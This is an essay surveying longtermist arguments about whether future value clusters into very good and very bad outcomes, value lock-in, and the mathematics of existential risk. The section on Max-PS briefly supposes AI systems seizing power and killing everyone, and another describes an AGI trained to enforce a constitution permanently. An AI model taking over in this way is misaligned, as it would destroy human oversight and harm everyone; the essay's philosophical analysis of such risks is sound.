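If humanity survives, the future could have almost any value on this scale, but the likely futures might cluster near the top or the bottom. Bostrom raised this possibility in a 2013 email that Beckstead published with his post on astronomical waste. If likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, the concept of existential risk is a useful guide, because we mainly need to know how probable the bad ones are. If many futures of intermediate quality are about equally plausible, the concept is less useful and we need "a more complicated calculation".

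Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", getting ever closer to the best course open to them. He offered the second reason only as a thought, and he conceded that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, with continuous effects on how well things turn out. Beckstead agreed that a key question is whether civilisations that last long enough naturally approach the best outcome or could settle into many different states. He replied that we can't conclude from the size of the future alone that preventing existential catastrophes matters more than other lasting improvements, unless we can be highly confident that these civilisations approach the best outcome.

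### Two clusters

*Beyond Existential Risk*, written by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, turns Bostrom's remark into a claim called Dichotomy. The claim concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of that difference is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one peak at low or near-zero value, another at high value, and little probability between them.

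Suppose the values of all possible futures fall into two clusters, one between 0 and 0.02 and the other between 0.93 and 0.95. Improving a future within its cluster can add at most 0.02, while moving it from the lower cluster to the upper one adds at least 0.91. We would therefore lose very little by following Maxipok and considering only the probability of avoiding the lower cluster.

The words "no matter what actions we take" are essential. Suppose surviving futures all clustered around 0.5, but a reform could shift the whole cluster to 0.6. There would be two clusters both before and after the reform, yet the reform would add a great deal of value without making survival more likely.

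One possible basis for Dichotomy is a low ceiling on value, which has the difficulties already described. Forethought considers two others that don't require a ceiling. Good civilisations might converge on the best future, or the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that only those uses matter.

### Convergence on the best future

Forethought interprets Bostrom as suggesting that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. Similarly, an object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled by gravity into orbit or onto the surface, while one that stays far enough away escapes.

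For surviving futures to cluster near the top, people with power would have to form an accurate view of what makes the future good, care enough to act on it, and still be able to do so. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) expresses doubt that all three conditions are likely to hold, though a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching a future near the top.

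Present-day agreement gives some support to the idea that people would reach the same view. People with very different outlooks want health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. But health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people can agree about them while having different ultimate aims. With advanced technology, someone who valued only pleasant experience might want to create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who valued the satisfaction of preferences might find that those minds had hardly any preferences to satisfy. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

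Moral progress is another reason for hope, since many societies have abolished slavery and given women more rights. However, we judge past values by modern ones, so we would probably see progress whichever way values had changed. Many of these reforms also depended on people who could protest and strike on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, nor can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

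Better reasoning, perhaps with help from AI systems far more capable than we are, would remove many factual and logical errors. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, whether or not moral realism (the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks) is true. If it is true, careful thinkers might all discover the same facts, but those facts could be so strange or demanding that few people would want to act on them. If it is false, what is good might depend on what each of us would want after ideal reflection, and there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions.

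Two people who became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks human nature alone is extremely unlikely to lead them to the same answers, given how many possible answers there are.

Defenders of convergence can reply that this overlooks people who want to do whatever is best, rather than to help chickens or cows in particular. Such people would be uncertain about what is best, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that sharing what they know would bring their probabilities closer together. But the best-known theorems assume that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and people with different moral intuitions may not. Defenders would also still need to show that most people with power would have this aim.

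### The indifferent dictator

Accurate beliefs would not be enough if a single immortal dictator ruled the world. He might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs always motivate the people who hold them, he might refuse to listen to moral arguments to keep his desires from changing. He could also commit his resources to his present projects, so that he could not redirect them if he later changed his mind.

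A world without a dictator could miss the best future for similar reasons. Voters might put their own interests first, or earlier decisions might have closed off the best options. Competition between societies could also push them all towards a single form that nobody chose. Forethought notes that this would produce two clusters as well, because every surviving civilisation would end up with about the same value, possibly far below the best. Forethought doubts that such forces would be irresistible, since future people would probably understand them and could coordinate to stop them.

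### Growing richer and more generous

A more economic argument for convergence starts from the fact that people can get only so much use out of spending on themselves. Suppose that a person's preferences have the quasilinear form

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what the person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less to their utility, U, than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about as much as the last. For example, if U = 10 ln x + 0.001y, one more unit of x adds about 10/x and one more unit of y adds 0.001. These amounts are equal when x is 10,000, so the person spends the first 10,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral aims.

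A person might spend nothing on moral aims if they had 10,000 units of resources, 99 per cent if they had a million, and 99.999 per cent if they had a billion. If they cared a tenth as much about morality, they would still spend 99.99 per cent of a billion units that way. It seems that if future people are rich enough, they will spend nearly all their resources on moral aims unless they have essentially no desire to do good.

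But the formula shows only that most resources go to whichever desires diminish most slowly, and those need not be moral ones. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Some selfish desires have a limit for each individual but not for the group. The richest person alive may have no further use for wealth, but if a million people all want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People with slowly diminishing moral desires could also be mistaken about what is good, and use their galaxies to build temples to their god.

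The behaviour of today's billionaires gives the argument little support. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence about people who might own galaxies, but it doesn't suggest that generosity rises automatically with wealth.

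Altruists might also gain influence by saving more than people who care mainly about the present, which would increase their share of the world's wealth over long periods. But patient people can be selfish or misguided too, and humanity may make its most important decisions before the altruists' share has grown much.

### A narrow target

Without convergence, the chance of a near-best future depends partly on how many kinds of future would qualify. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very few would, even among futures in which everyone is rich, free and satisfied. For example, a universe of minds that feel only bliss would miss much of the possible value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, while a universe of curious, sociable and striving people would waste most of its resources if only bliss matters. A society could also go wrong with digital minds, either by treating beings who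 matter as property or by giving control of the world to beings who care about nothing worthwhile.

People in such a future might not notice what they had lost, and might even have engineered themselves or their children to be content. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we also tend to raise our standards when we get what we wanted. A future that looks nearly perfect to us might look to its inhabitants like only a good start.

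To show how one flaw can do so much damage, they offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value of the future is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we treat that as the best feasible future, about 81 per cent of futures achieve less than a tenth of its value, and about 1.5 per cent achieve more than half. In a six-factor example from Forethought, five factors average 0.93 but the sixth is 0.03, so the whole future is worth only 0.02.

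The toy model supports a narrow target but not Dichotomy. Its futures cluster near the bottom and become steadily rarer towards the top, with no second cluster. About 18 per cent have between a tenth and a half of the best future's value. Raising one factor from 0.2 to 0.3 makes a future 50 per cent better, whatever its other factors are. The exact shares of futures in each range mean little, because they depend on the model having five independent factors. If civilisations that did well on one factor usually did well on the others, many more futures would be near the top.

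A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. It would be more surprising if people reached a near-best future while pursuing only their own interests. Trade has made the world richer without anyone intending it, but people who seek only their own good have little reason to create happy strangers. They might even gain by creating digital servants with a low quality of life.

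### Trade between value systems

People who do aim at the best future might not need everyone else to share their values. Suppose most people think Common-sense utopia is about as good as a future can be, and a small group of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would then consider the future close to the best.

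*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of people who want to reduce wild animal suffering and deep ecologists who value nature for itself. If the animal welfarists use the methods that interfere least with what the ecologists value, each side gets 60 units of value for certain, instead of an expected 50 from a winner-take-all contest. Some compromises can serve both sides with the same resources. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both.

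Trade achieves much less when each side thinks value is proportional to resources and wants to use them in its own very specific way. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples to a different god have little to offer each other, so the result depends mainly on how much each group starts with. Forethought guesses that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those whose desires grow with resources in this way as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about 1 per cent of that group. If they are right about what is good, an equal division with no useful trades would give a future worth about 0.01.

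Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If the threat succeeds, the people who care about animals have less to spend on what they value, and if it fails, the animals may suffer. On views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, the harm from carrying out a few such threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. Majorities could also prevent useful trades by banning things that only a minority values.

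After considering convergence and trade, Forethought puts the expected value of a surviving future at 5 to 10 per cent of the best. MacAskill had earlier put it below 1 per cent, then raised his estimate to around 10 per cent and later lowered it slightly. These averages don't show whether futures cluster near the top or the bottom (dichotomy). A guaranteed future 7 per cent as good as the best has the same expected value as a 7 per cent chance of the best future and a 93 per cent chance of a worthless one, but only the gamble fits dichotomy.

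### The best uses of resources

Futures could fall into two clusters even if civilisations did not converge, provided that the best way of using resources was vastly better than the others. Forethought calls whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the physical system that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that used its resources for anything else, however pleasant, would achieve almost no value compared with one that filled the universe with valorium.

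Forethought calls the underlying claim Extremity of the Best. To make it precise, we start with D, the probability distribution of how efficiently future people will turn resources into value, assuming no near-term extinction. We then derive two narrower distributions. D° includes only uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient use in D. D* includes only uses with positive value, and leaves out any that are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D. The claim is that

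E(D*) < E(D°) / 1,000

E stands for the expected value, so the inequality requires ordinary good uses of resources to be, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the very best. Dichotomy could hold with a smaller gap. If ordinary good uses were on average a five-hundredth as efficient as the best, the inequality would be false, but a future consisting entirely of them would still be worth only about 0.002.

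The claim does not follow from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Forethought points out that almost every possible arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. We have to compare the best uses of matter with the uses people are likely to choose. Some people will probably try to do as much good as they can, and a much smaller number might try to do as much harm as they can, which adds some probability at both ends of the distribution.

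### Ecstasy and logarithms

Some people describe experiences that seem far better than ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. If we take that literally and assume the happiness lasted five seconds, each second was worth more than 60 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, but think the remarks are still some evidence of how extreme the experiences were.

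Forethought also cites a preliminary survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. Over half thought the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second, and many gave much higher ratios. Gaps like these are common in heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare values can be far larger than typical ones. But a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, and remembered feelings may be hard to quantify.

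Experiments on perception suggest the opposite. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the intensity of a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation. The law holds approximately for light, sound and weight, and there is some evidence that it holds for pleasant feelings too. If it does, even a huge increase in whatever causes pleasure might add only modestly to the pleasure.

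The law may hold within each kind of experience even if the differences between kinds are enormous. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, yet holding one newborn may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. Russell compared love with the rest of life, and Dostoevsky did the same with epileptic bliss, so both were comparing different kinds of experience.

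Forethought tests our intuitions with a choice between ten years that are always as good as the best experiences of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so if you prefer the ten good years, you seem to think that the best possible experience is at most about 1,200 times as good as your own best. Most people would probably prefer the ten years or be unsure. In informal polls, people also generally refused a 50 per cent risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experience, though a wish not to die might explain that.

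Our imaginations may be a poor guide here. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and reproduce, not to be happy. In a few minutes, a predator can destroy all of an animal's chances of having offspring, but nothing good can improve those chances by as much in that time. This may be why it is much easier to cause people terrible pain than rapturous joy. Other minds might be capable of joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

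These arguments all assume that only pleasure and pain matter. If value comes from satisfying preferences, we would need to know whether a being that wants something a thousand times more strongly also benefits a thousand times more from getting it. If the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, it is hard even to say what evidence would show that the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic about Extremity of the Best.

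Moorhouse and MacAskill sound more confident that value is heavy-tailed, but their argument that a near-best future is a narrow target needs only a much weaker claim, that a small fraction of likely uses of resources are more than half as efficient as the best. If most other uses were a quarter as efficient, the target would still be narrow, but a civilisation that missed it could reach 0.25.

### A universe divided

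Even if Extremity of the Best is true, different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose that one group has 30 per cent of the resources and turns all of them into valorium, while the others use theirs a thousandth as efficiently. The future is then worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3007

If the first group had 31 per cent instead, the future would be worth about 0.31. This increase is worth as much as raising the chance of the best feasible future by one percentage point, with extinction otherwise, though it would hardly count as preventing a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to convergence, since some groups might move towards the best future while others never do. Individuals can also divide their resources, spending some on themselves, some on what is really good and some on mistaken ideals.

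One reply is that with enough groups, the differences between them might average out. Suppose that 1,000 groups of equal size each have an independent 30 per cent chance of using their resources well. The proportion that does so will almost always be between 26 and 34 per cent, so surviving futures would all be worth about 0.3. Surviving until the resources are divided would then matter most.

This would produce a cluster, but the cluster could still move. If better public debate before the division raised each group's chance from 30 to 31 per cent, the expected value of every surviving future would rise by 0.01. The reply therefore works only if we can do almost nothing to affect those chances. The groups must also be largely independent. If they all copied a few powerful cultures, there would be far fewer separate chances to average, and the outcomes would vary much more.

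Someone can find Extremity of the Best very plausible and still expect futures of intermediate value. Suppose that nobody can achieve much of value without long and thorough moral reflection. If that reflection reaches the right conclusions and people use 40 per cent of the universe's resources accordingly, the future might be worth about 0.4.

### Averaging over uncertainty

Forethought's other general objection is that nobody knows which account of the future is right. Suppose we give equal credence to two hypotheses. Under the first, half of all futures are worth about 0 and half about 0.95. Under the second, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaging the two distributions gives a 40 per cent probability that the future will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so our overall distribution is not divided into two clusters even though we take Dichotomy seriously.

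This average treats the best feasible future as equally valuable on both hypotheses. If the best future would be a thousand times more valuable under Dichotomy, that hypothesis might dominate our decisions even if we thought it unlikely. It therefore matters whether we have any reason to think that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true.

Forethought argues that if civilisations don't tend towards the best future, there could still be objective moral facts, because people might ignore them or refuse to learn them. This answers a possible objection that a lack of convergence means there are probably no such facts, and that less is at stake without them. Some people who reject moral realism would also deny that less is at stake. They can consistently say that helping the poor would have mattered even if they had never cared about it.

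The reply is more promising for Extremity of the Best. To compare moral theories, we need a common unit. One method is to assume that some ordinary difference, such as whether you stubbed your toe today, is the same size on every theory. Similarly, we could set the value of an ordinary good use of resources at 1 on every theory. Suppose we have 90 per cent credence in a theory on which the best use is worth 10, and 9 per cent credence in one on which it is worth 1,000. The first contributes 9 to the expected value of the best use and the second contributes 90, so the less likely theory matters more.

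But we have no reason to stop at 1,000. If we have 0.9 per cent credence in a theory on which the best use is worth 100,000, that theory contributes 900 to the expected value. A theory with a tenth of that credence and a best use worth 10 million contributes 9,000. For the contributions to stop growing, our credence would have to fall at least a hundredfold at each step, and Forethought thinks we know too little to justify that. If the contributions kept growing, the expected value of the best use would exceed any finite number, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg game, and our decisions would always depend on theories more extreme than any we had yet considered.

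Physical limits don't clearly solve this problem. They restrict how much computation a given amount of energy can support, but not how much value a moral theory can assign to the best computation. If we set a maximum ratio, the most extreme theory we allowed would still tend to dominate.

Other methods of comparison lead to very different recommendations. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a cautious option with a 90 per cent chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They divide their credence equally between the same three utilitarian views as before, which differ on whether value has a ceiling or a floor. If we treat the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible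 future as the same on all three views, the cautious option is far better. If we equalise how much value varies on each view, the two options are close. If we compare the views in pairs, matching them wherever they seem to agree, the ambitious option is much better.

Even if we solved the problem of comparing theories, dividing resources could still lead to an intermediate future. On a theory where valorium is worth ten million times as much as anything else, a group that turned 30 per cent of the universe into valorium would achieve about 30 per cent of the best possible value.

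### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Defenders of Bostrom can object that his remark doesn't require a pattern that nothing we do could change. He said only that "likely scenarios" fall "relatively sharply" into two categories. They can make the weaker claim that most of the things humanity might lock in that have predictable effects and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Each of these would count as an existential catastrophe even if the threshold were a loss of 90 per cent of the future's value. This claim allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

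The five-factor toy model shows how this could be true, since permanently reducing one factor from 0.5 to 0.04 would destroy 92 per cent of the value. But reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 would destroy only 20 per cent, and the model gives no reason to think the larger loss is more common. Defenders of the weaker claim would have to show that lasting mistakes about values, rights or the ownership of space are usually drastic.

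## Whether changes in quality last

A mistake about values or rights can ruin the long-term future only if it lasts. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the most common objections to working on the quality of the future is that the effects will "wash out". Laws lapse, empires fall, and children disagree with their parents. Five centuries is a long time for a reform to last by historical standards, but it is only 0.05 per cent of a million-year future. Extinction seems to be an exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it. People who accept both points conclude that we can predictably affect whether humanity has a long future, but not how good that future will be.

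An improvement can wash out because it fades, or because the same improvement would have come later anyway. Either way, after some date the world is no better than it would have been without it.

### A 1 per cent improvement that fades

Suppose a reform makes everything 1 per cent better. It is sure to last for a century, and after that it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each further century. The expected number of centuries it lasts is

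1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

A million years contains 10,000 centuries. If the centuries would otherwise be equally good, the reform adds 1 per cent of the value of ten centuries, or 0.001 per cent of the total value of the future. If the best centuries come late, it adds even less. Ord allows for fading in his framework by multiplying a change by a decay curve, which starts at 1 and falls over time. He also suggests a cruder method, in which the change keeps its full strength for a fixed period and then vanishes. With a period of ten centuries, this method gives the same answer here.

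Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that lock-in makes the reform permanent. That chance adds 5 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent of the total, which is fifty times what the reform adds if it fades. About 98 per cent of the reform's expected value then comes from the chance that it is permanent.

Making the reform sturdier without making it permanent does much less. If it had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century, it would last 100 centuries on average and add 0.01 per cent. Ord requires a "lasting" change to last for a tenth of humanity's future, which here is 100,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the reform would need a risk of failure below 0.07 per cent a century. We can't tell from history whether any institution is that secure, because even one with a 3 per cent risk of collapse each century would have a better than even chance of surviving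 for 2,000 years.

### Reforms that would have come anyway

A reform that lasts for ever may still have made only a brief difference. Ord therefore requires a permanent improvement to be "truly contingent", meaning that it would never have happened otherwise. He thinks it is much easier for efforts to reduce existential risk to pass this test, because an existential catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. (Even then, somebody else might have prevented the catastrophe.)

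In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Historians disagree about why Britain turned against slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery in the sugar colonies no longer suited Britain's changing economy. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave system was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) emphasises the political circumstances of the American Revolution, which gave people in Britain new reasons to oppose slavery. Economic change might have ended slavery without the campaigners if Williams is right, but if Brown is right, the campaign could easily have come much later.

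But a delay of a century or two is tiny compared with a million years. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that slavery would have ended 100 years later anyway, and a 10 per cent chance that it would have lasted for the whole million years. If abolition is permanent, its expected benefit is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,090 years without slavery

All but 90 of those years come from the 10 per cent chance. Historians can help us judge whether slavery would have survived the nineteenth century, but they have little evidence about the next 10,000 centuries. Abolition might also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

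MacAskill's book also describes deliberate attempts to make values permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Forethought cites these purges as evidence that powerful people will try to entrench their values when they can. They are weaker evidence that such people will succeed, since Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy after succeeding her.

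### A constitution that enforces itself

Forethought argues that new technology could solve Mary's problem. Rulers have always died, and they have never been able to choose the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Constant change in the past therefore doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable movement doesn't show that it will never settle in one slot.

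The most detailed proposal is in *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought summarises. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then give the AGI control of the country, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. Keeping copies in many places would protect the system against accidents. Because the AGI might change as it learned, the government could also periodically reload the original version to check that later versions still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution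 means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to verify their goals. A country could also use it alone, and its constitution might then last as long as the country kept a share of global power.

Forethought describes several other ways values could outlast a generation. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into computers, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the next generation might not need a police state, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. People might also fix their own beliefs, for example by giving themselves unshakeable certainty that their religion is true. Even without a dictator, parents might pass on the prevailing moral views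 so faithfully that nobody would be left to challenge them.

Unexpected events could still upset such plans, but Forethought expects them to become rarer. Once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, new technology would no longer overturn governments. Advanced AI would make it easier to predict floods and epidemics, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

Society could still change a great deal after lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a feature locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. If the United States or China became permanently dominant, its system of government might be unrecognisable after 10,000 years, but the long-term future might still depend heavily on which country had won.

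### Stars that nobody can conquer

Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent even if nobody intended it. Forethought gives several reasons to think that star systems would be defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to conquer, if everyone had the best possible technology. They are extremely far apart, and it is hard to hit a precise target from light-years away. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted to seize. Whoever settled a star first might therefore be able to keep it for as long as they liked.

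In that case, the rule for dividing the stars would matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. People could trade or give away stars later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

The division might also come sooner than one would expect. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy we can reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

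Permanence alone doesn't answer the washing-out objection, though. Forethought says that an effect must also have been avoidable and must change the expected value of the future. If the first owners keep their stars for ever, we still need to know which owners, or which rules for choosing them, are likely to lead to a better future. Someone who has no idea might accept that the division would be permanent and still not know how to influence it to improve the long-term future.

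### From ten years to a million

A group could turn temporary control into lasting control by repeatedly extending it. Forethought imagines a world government that can almost certainly stay in power for 10 years. The government uses those years to secure the next 20, uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to more than 1.3 million years. A government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁷). The reform in the earlier example also had a 90 per cent chance at each step, but each step was only a century, so its chance of lasting a million years was practically zero. If the government's risk of losing power started at 10 per cent and halved with each period, its chance of surviving all 17 would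 be about 81 per cent.

Many regimes have stayed in power for decades, but surviving for 40 years does not give a regime the means to survive for another 80. Without the new technologies, there is little reason to expect it to last that long.

### Doubts about lock-in

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that much of MacAskill's book depends on contentious claims, including that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Some people who take lock-in seriously also find the case for it thin. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own argument that this century matters so much, and describes the blog's main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

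The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed MacAskill's book, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias). He argued that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it still "rots". He added that immortality wouldn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing with one another. Hanson thought MacAskill's scenario depended on one AI system quickly becoming more powerful than everyone else combined, and he was sceptical that this would happen.

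The plan to reload an original AGI partly answers Hanson's point about values, since no firm can bring back its founder, with an unchanged mind, to judge what the firm has become. But even an AGI whose goals never change can make mistakes. Suppose a civilisation permanently commits itself to creating as much pleasure as possible, and its AI systems later accept a faulty argument that some new kind of mind feels twice as much pleasure. The civilisation might then fill space with minds that feel nothing, even though its official values had not changed.

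Hanson also expects that any power ruling the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last for ever. But a billion years is a thousand times as long as the million-year future in the earlier examples, so his prediction does little to support the claim that effects wash out. It matters more to someone who expects a trillion-year future, since a billion years is only 0.1 per cent of that. Hanson was more worried about MacAskill's proposed remedies, because a central authority strong enough to make the world pause and reflect on its values might itself become permanent.

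People who think lock-in is possible can't point to a case in which it has happened, but critics can't rule it out. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In the summary of his essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better …?*, MacAskill says he thinks events with such lasting effects are likely enough to make steering them very valuable, though he isn't very confident that they will occur. He also thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid, will begin within ten years.

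Any particular reform may be unlikely to become permanent even if lock-in is likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of lock-in this century, a 50 per cent chance that the reform survives until then, and a one-in-three chance that the same reform would otherwise have been missing. Multiplying these gives the 5 per cent in the earlier example. If each figure were a third as large, the result would be less than 0.2 per cent.

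### If only extinction lasts

Maxipok is the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought points out that if nothing except extinction had permanent effects, this would support a narrower rule instead of Maxipok. That rule, Max-PS, is to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives.

A global dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe if it never ended. But if every dictatorship eventually falls and its effects fade, preventing one doesn't improve the long-term future, however much it helps the people who would have lived under it. The same is true of preventing a collapse from which people would certainly recover. Anyone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects therefore can't appeal to the long-term future as a reason to prevent the other catastrophes that Maxipok covers.

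An AI takeover is a harder case. If AI systems seized power and killed everybody, they would probably build their own civilisation. Since humans built the AI systems, Forethought counts this as the survival of human-originating civilisation, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent it. To think that a takeover would be bad for the long-term future, we have to expect the AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. Forethought asks why we could judge this but not whether the future would be better if one country rather than another dominated the world. A sceptic could answer that any two human civilisations would be much more like each other than like a civilisation of machines. That seems reasonable, but a sceptic who says so concedes that some differences in quality can last.

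Even the benefit of preventing extinction depends on what would replace us. Suppose, roughly in line with Forethought's estimates, that there is a 50 per cent chance of another species rebuilding civilisation on Earth and, failing that, a 50 per cent chance of aliens settling our part of space. The chance that another civilisation replaces ours is then 75 per cent. A sceptic who can't predict the quality of civilisations might assume that the replacement would be as good as ours. Preventing human extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as it would be if nothing could replace us.

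### Survival doesn't last by itself

Humanity might avoid extinction this century and die out in the next. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, in which every century has the same value and the same risk, removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. Thorstad's other models show how hard it is to get a much larger value. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them, to 18 per cent, would be worth only five-ninths of a century like ours. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century, to 2 per cent, would be worth 45 centuries.

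Value might also grow over time. If it grew linearly, the tenth century from now would be ten times as valuable as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times. Cutting only this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth half as much as this century if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 50 times as much as this century if it is 0.2 per cent. If value grew with the square of time instead, the figures would be 4.5 and 49,950 times. Faster growth makes survival more valuable, but high continuing risk then reduces that value by a larger factor.

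*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that other writers overlook whether a reduction in risk lasts. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is correct only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years those lives would span. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century, whereas Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six.

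Thorstad also revises a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. Their most favourable estimate is about 12 cents per year of life saved. The cost rises to $50 if humanity also faces enough other dangers to bring the total risk to 20 per cent a century, and rises further to $250 if the spending reduces risk only in this century. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

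The "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall very low, would avoid these conclusions. If risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century after that, removing this century's risk is worth about 1,600 centuries like ours. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, removing it is worth only about 30.

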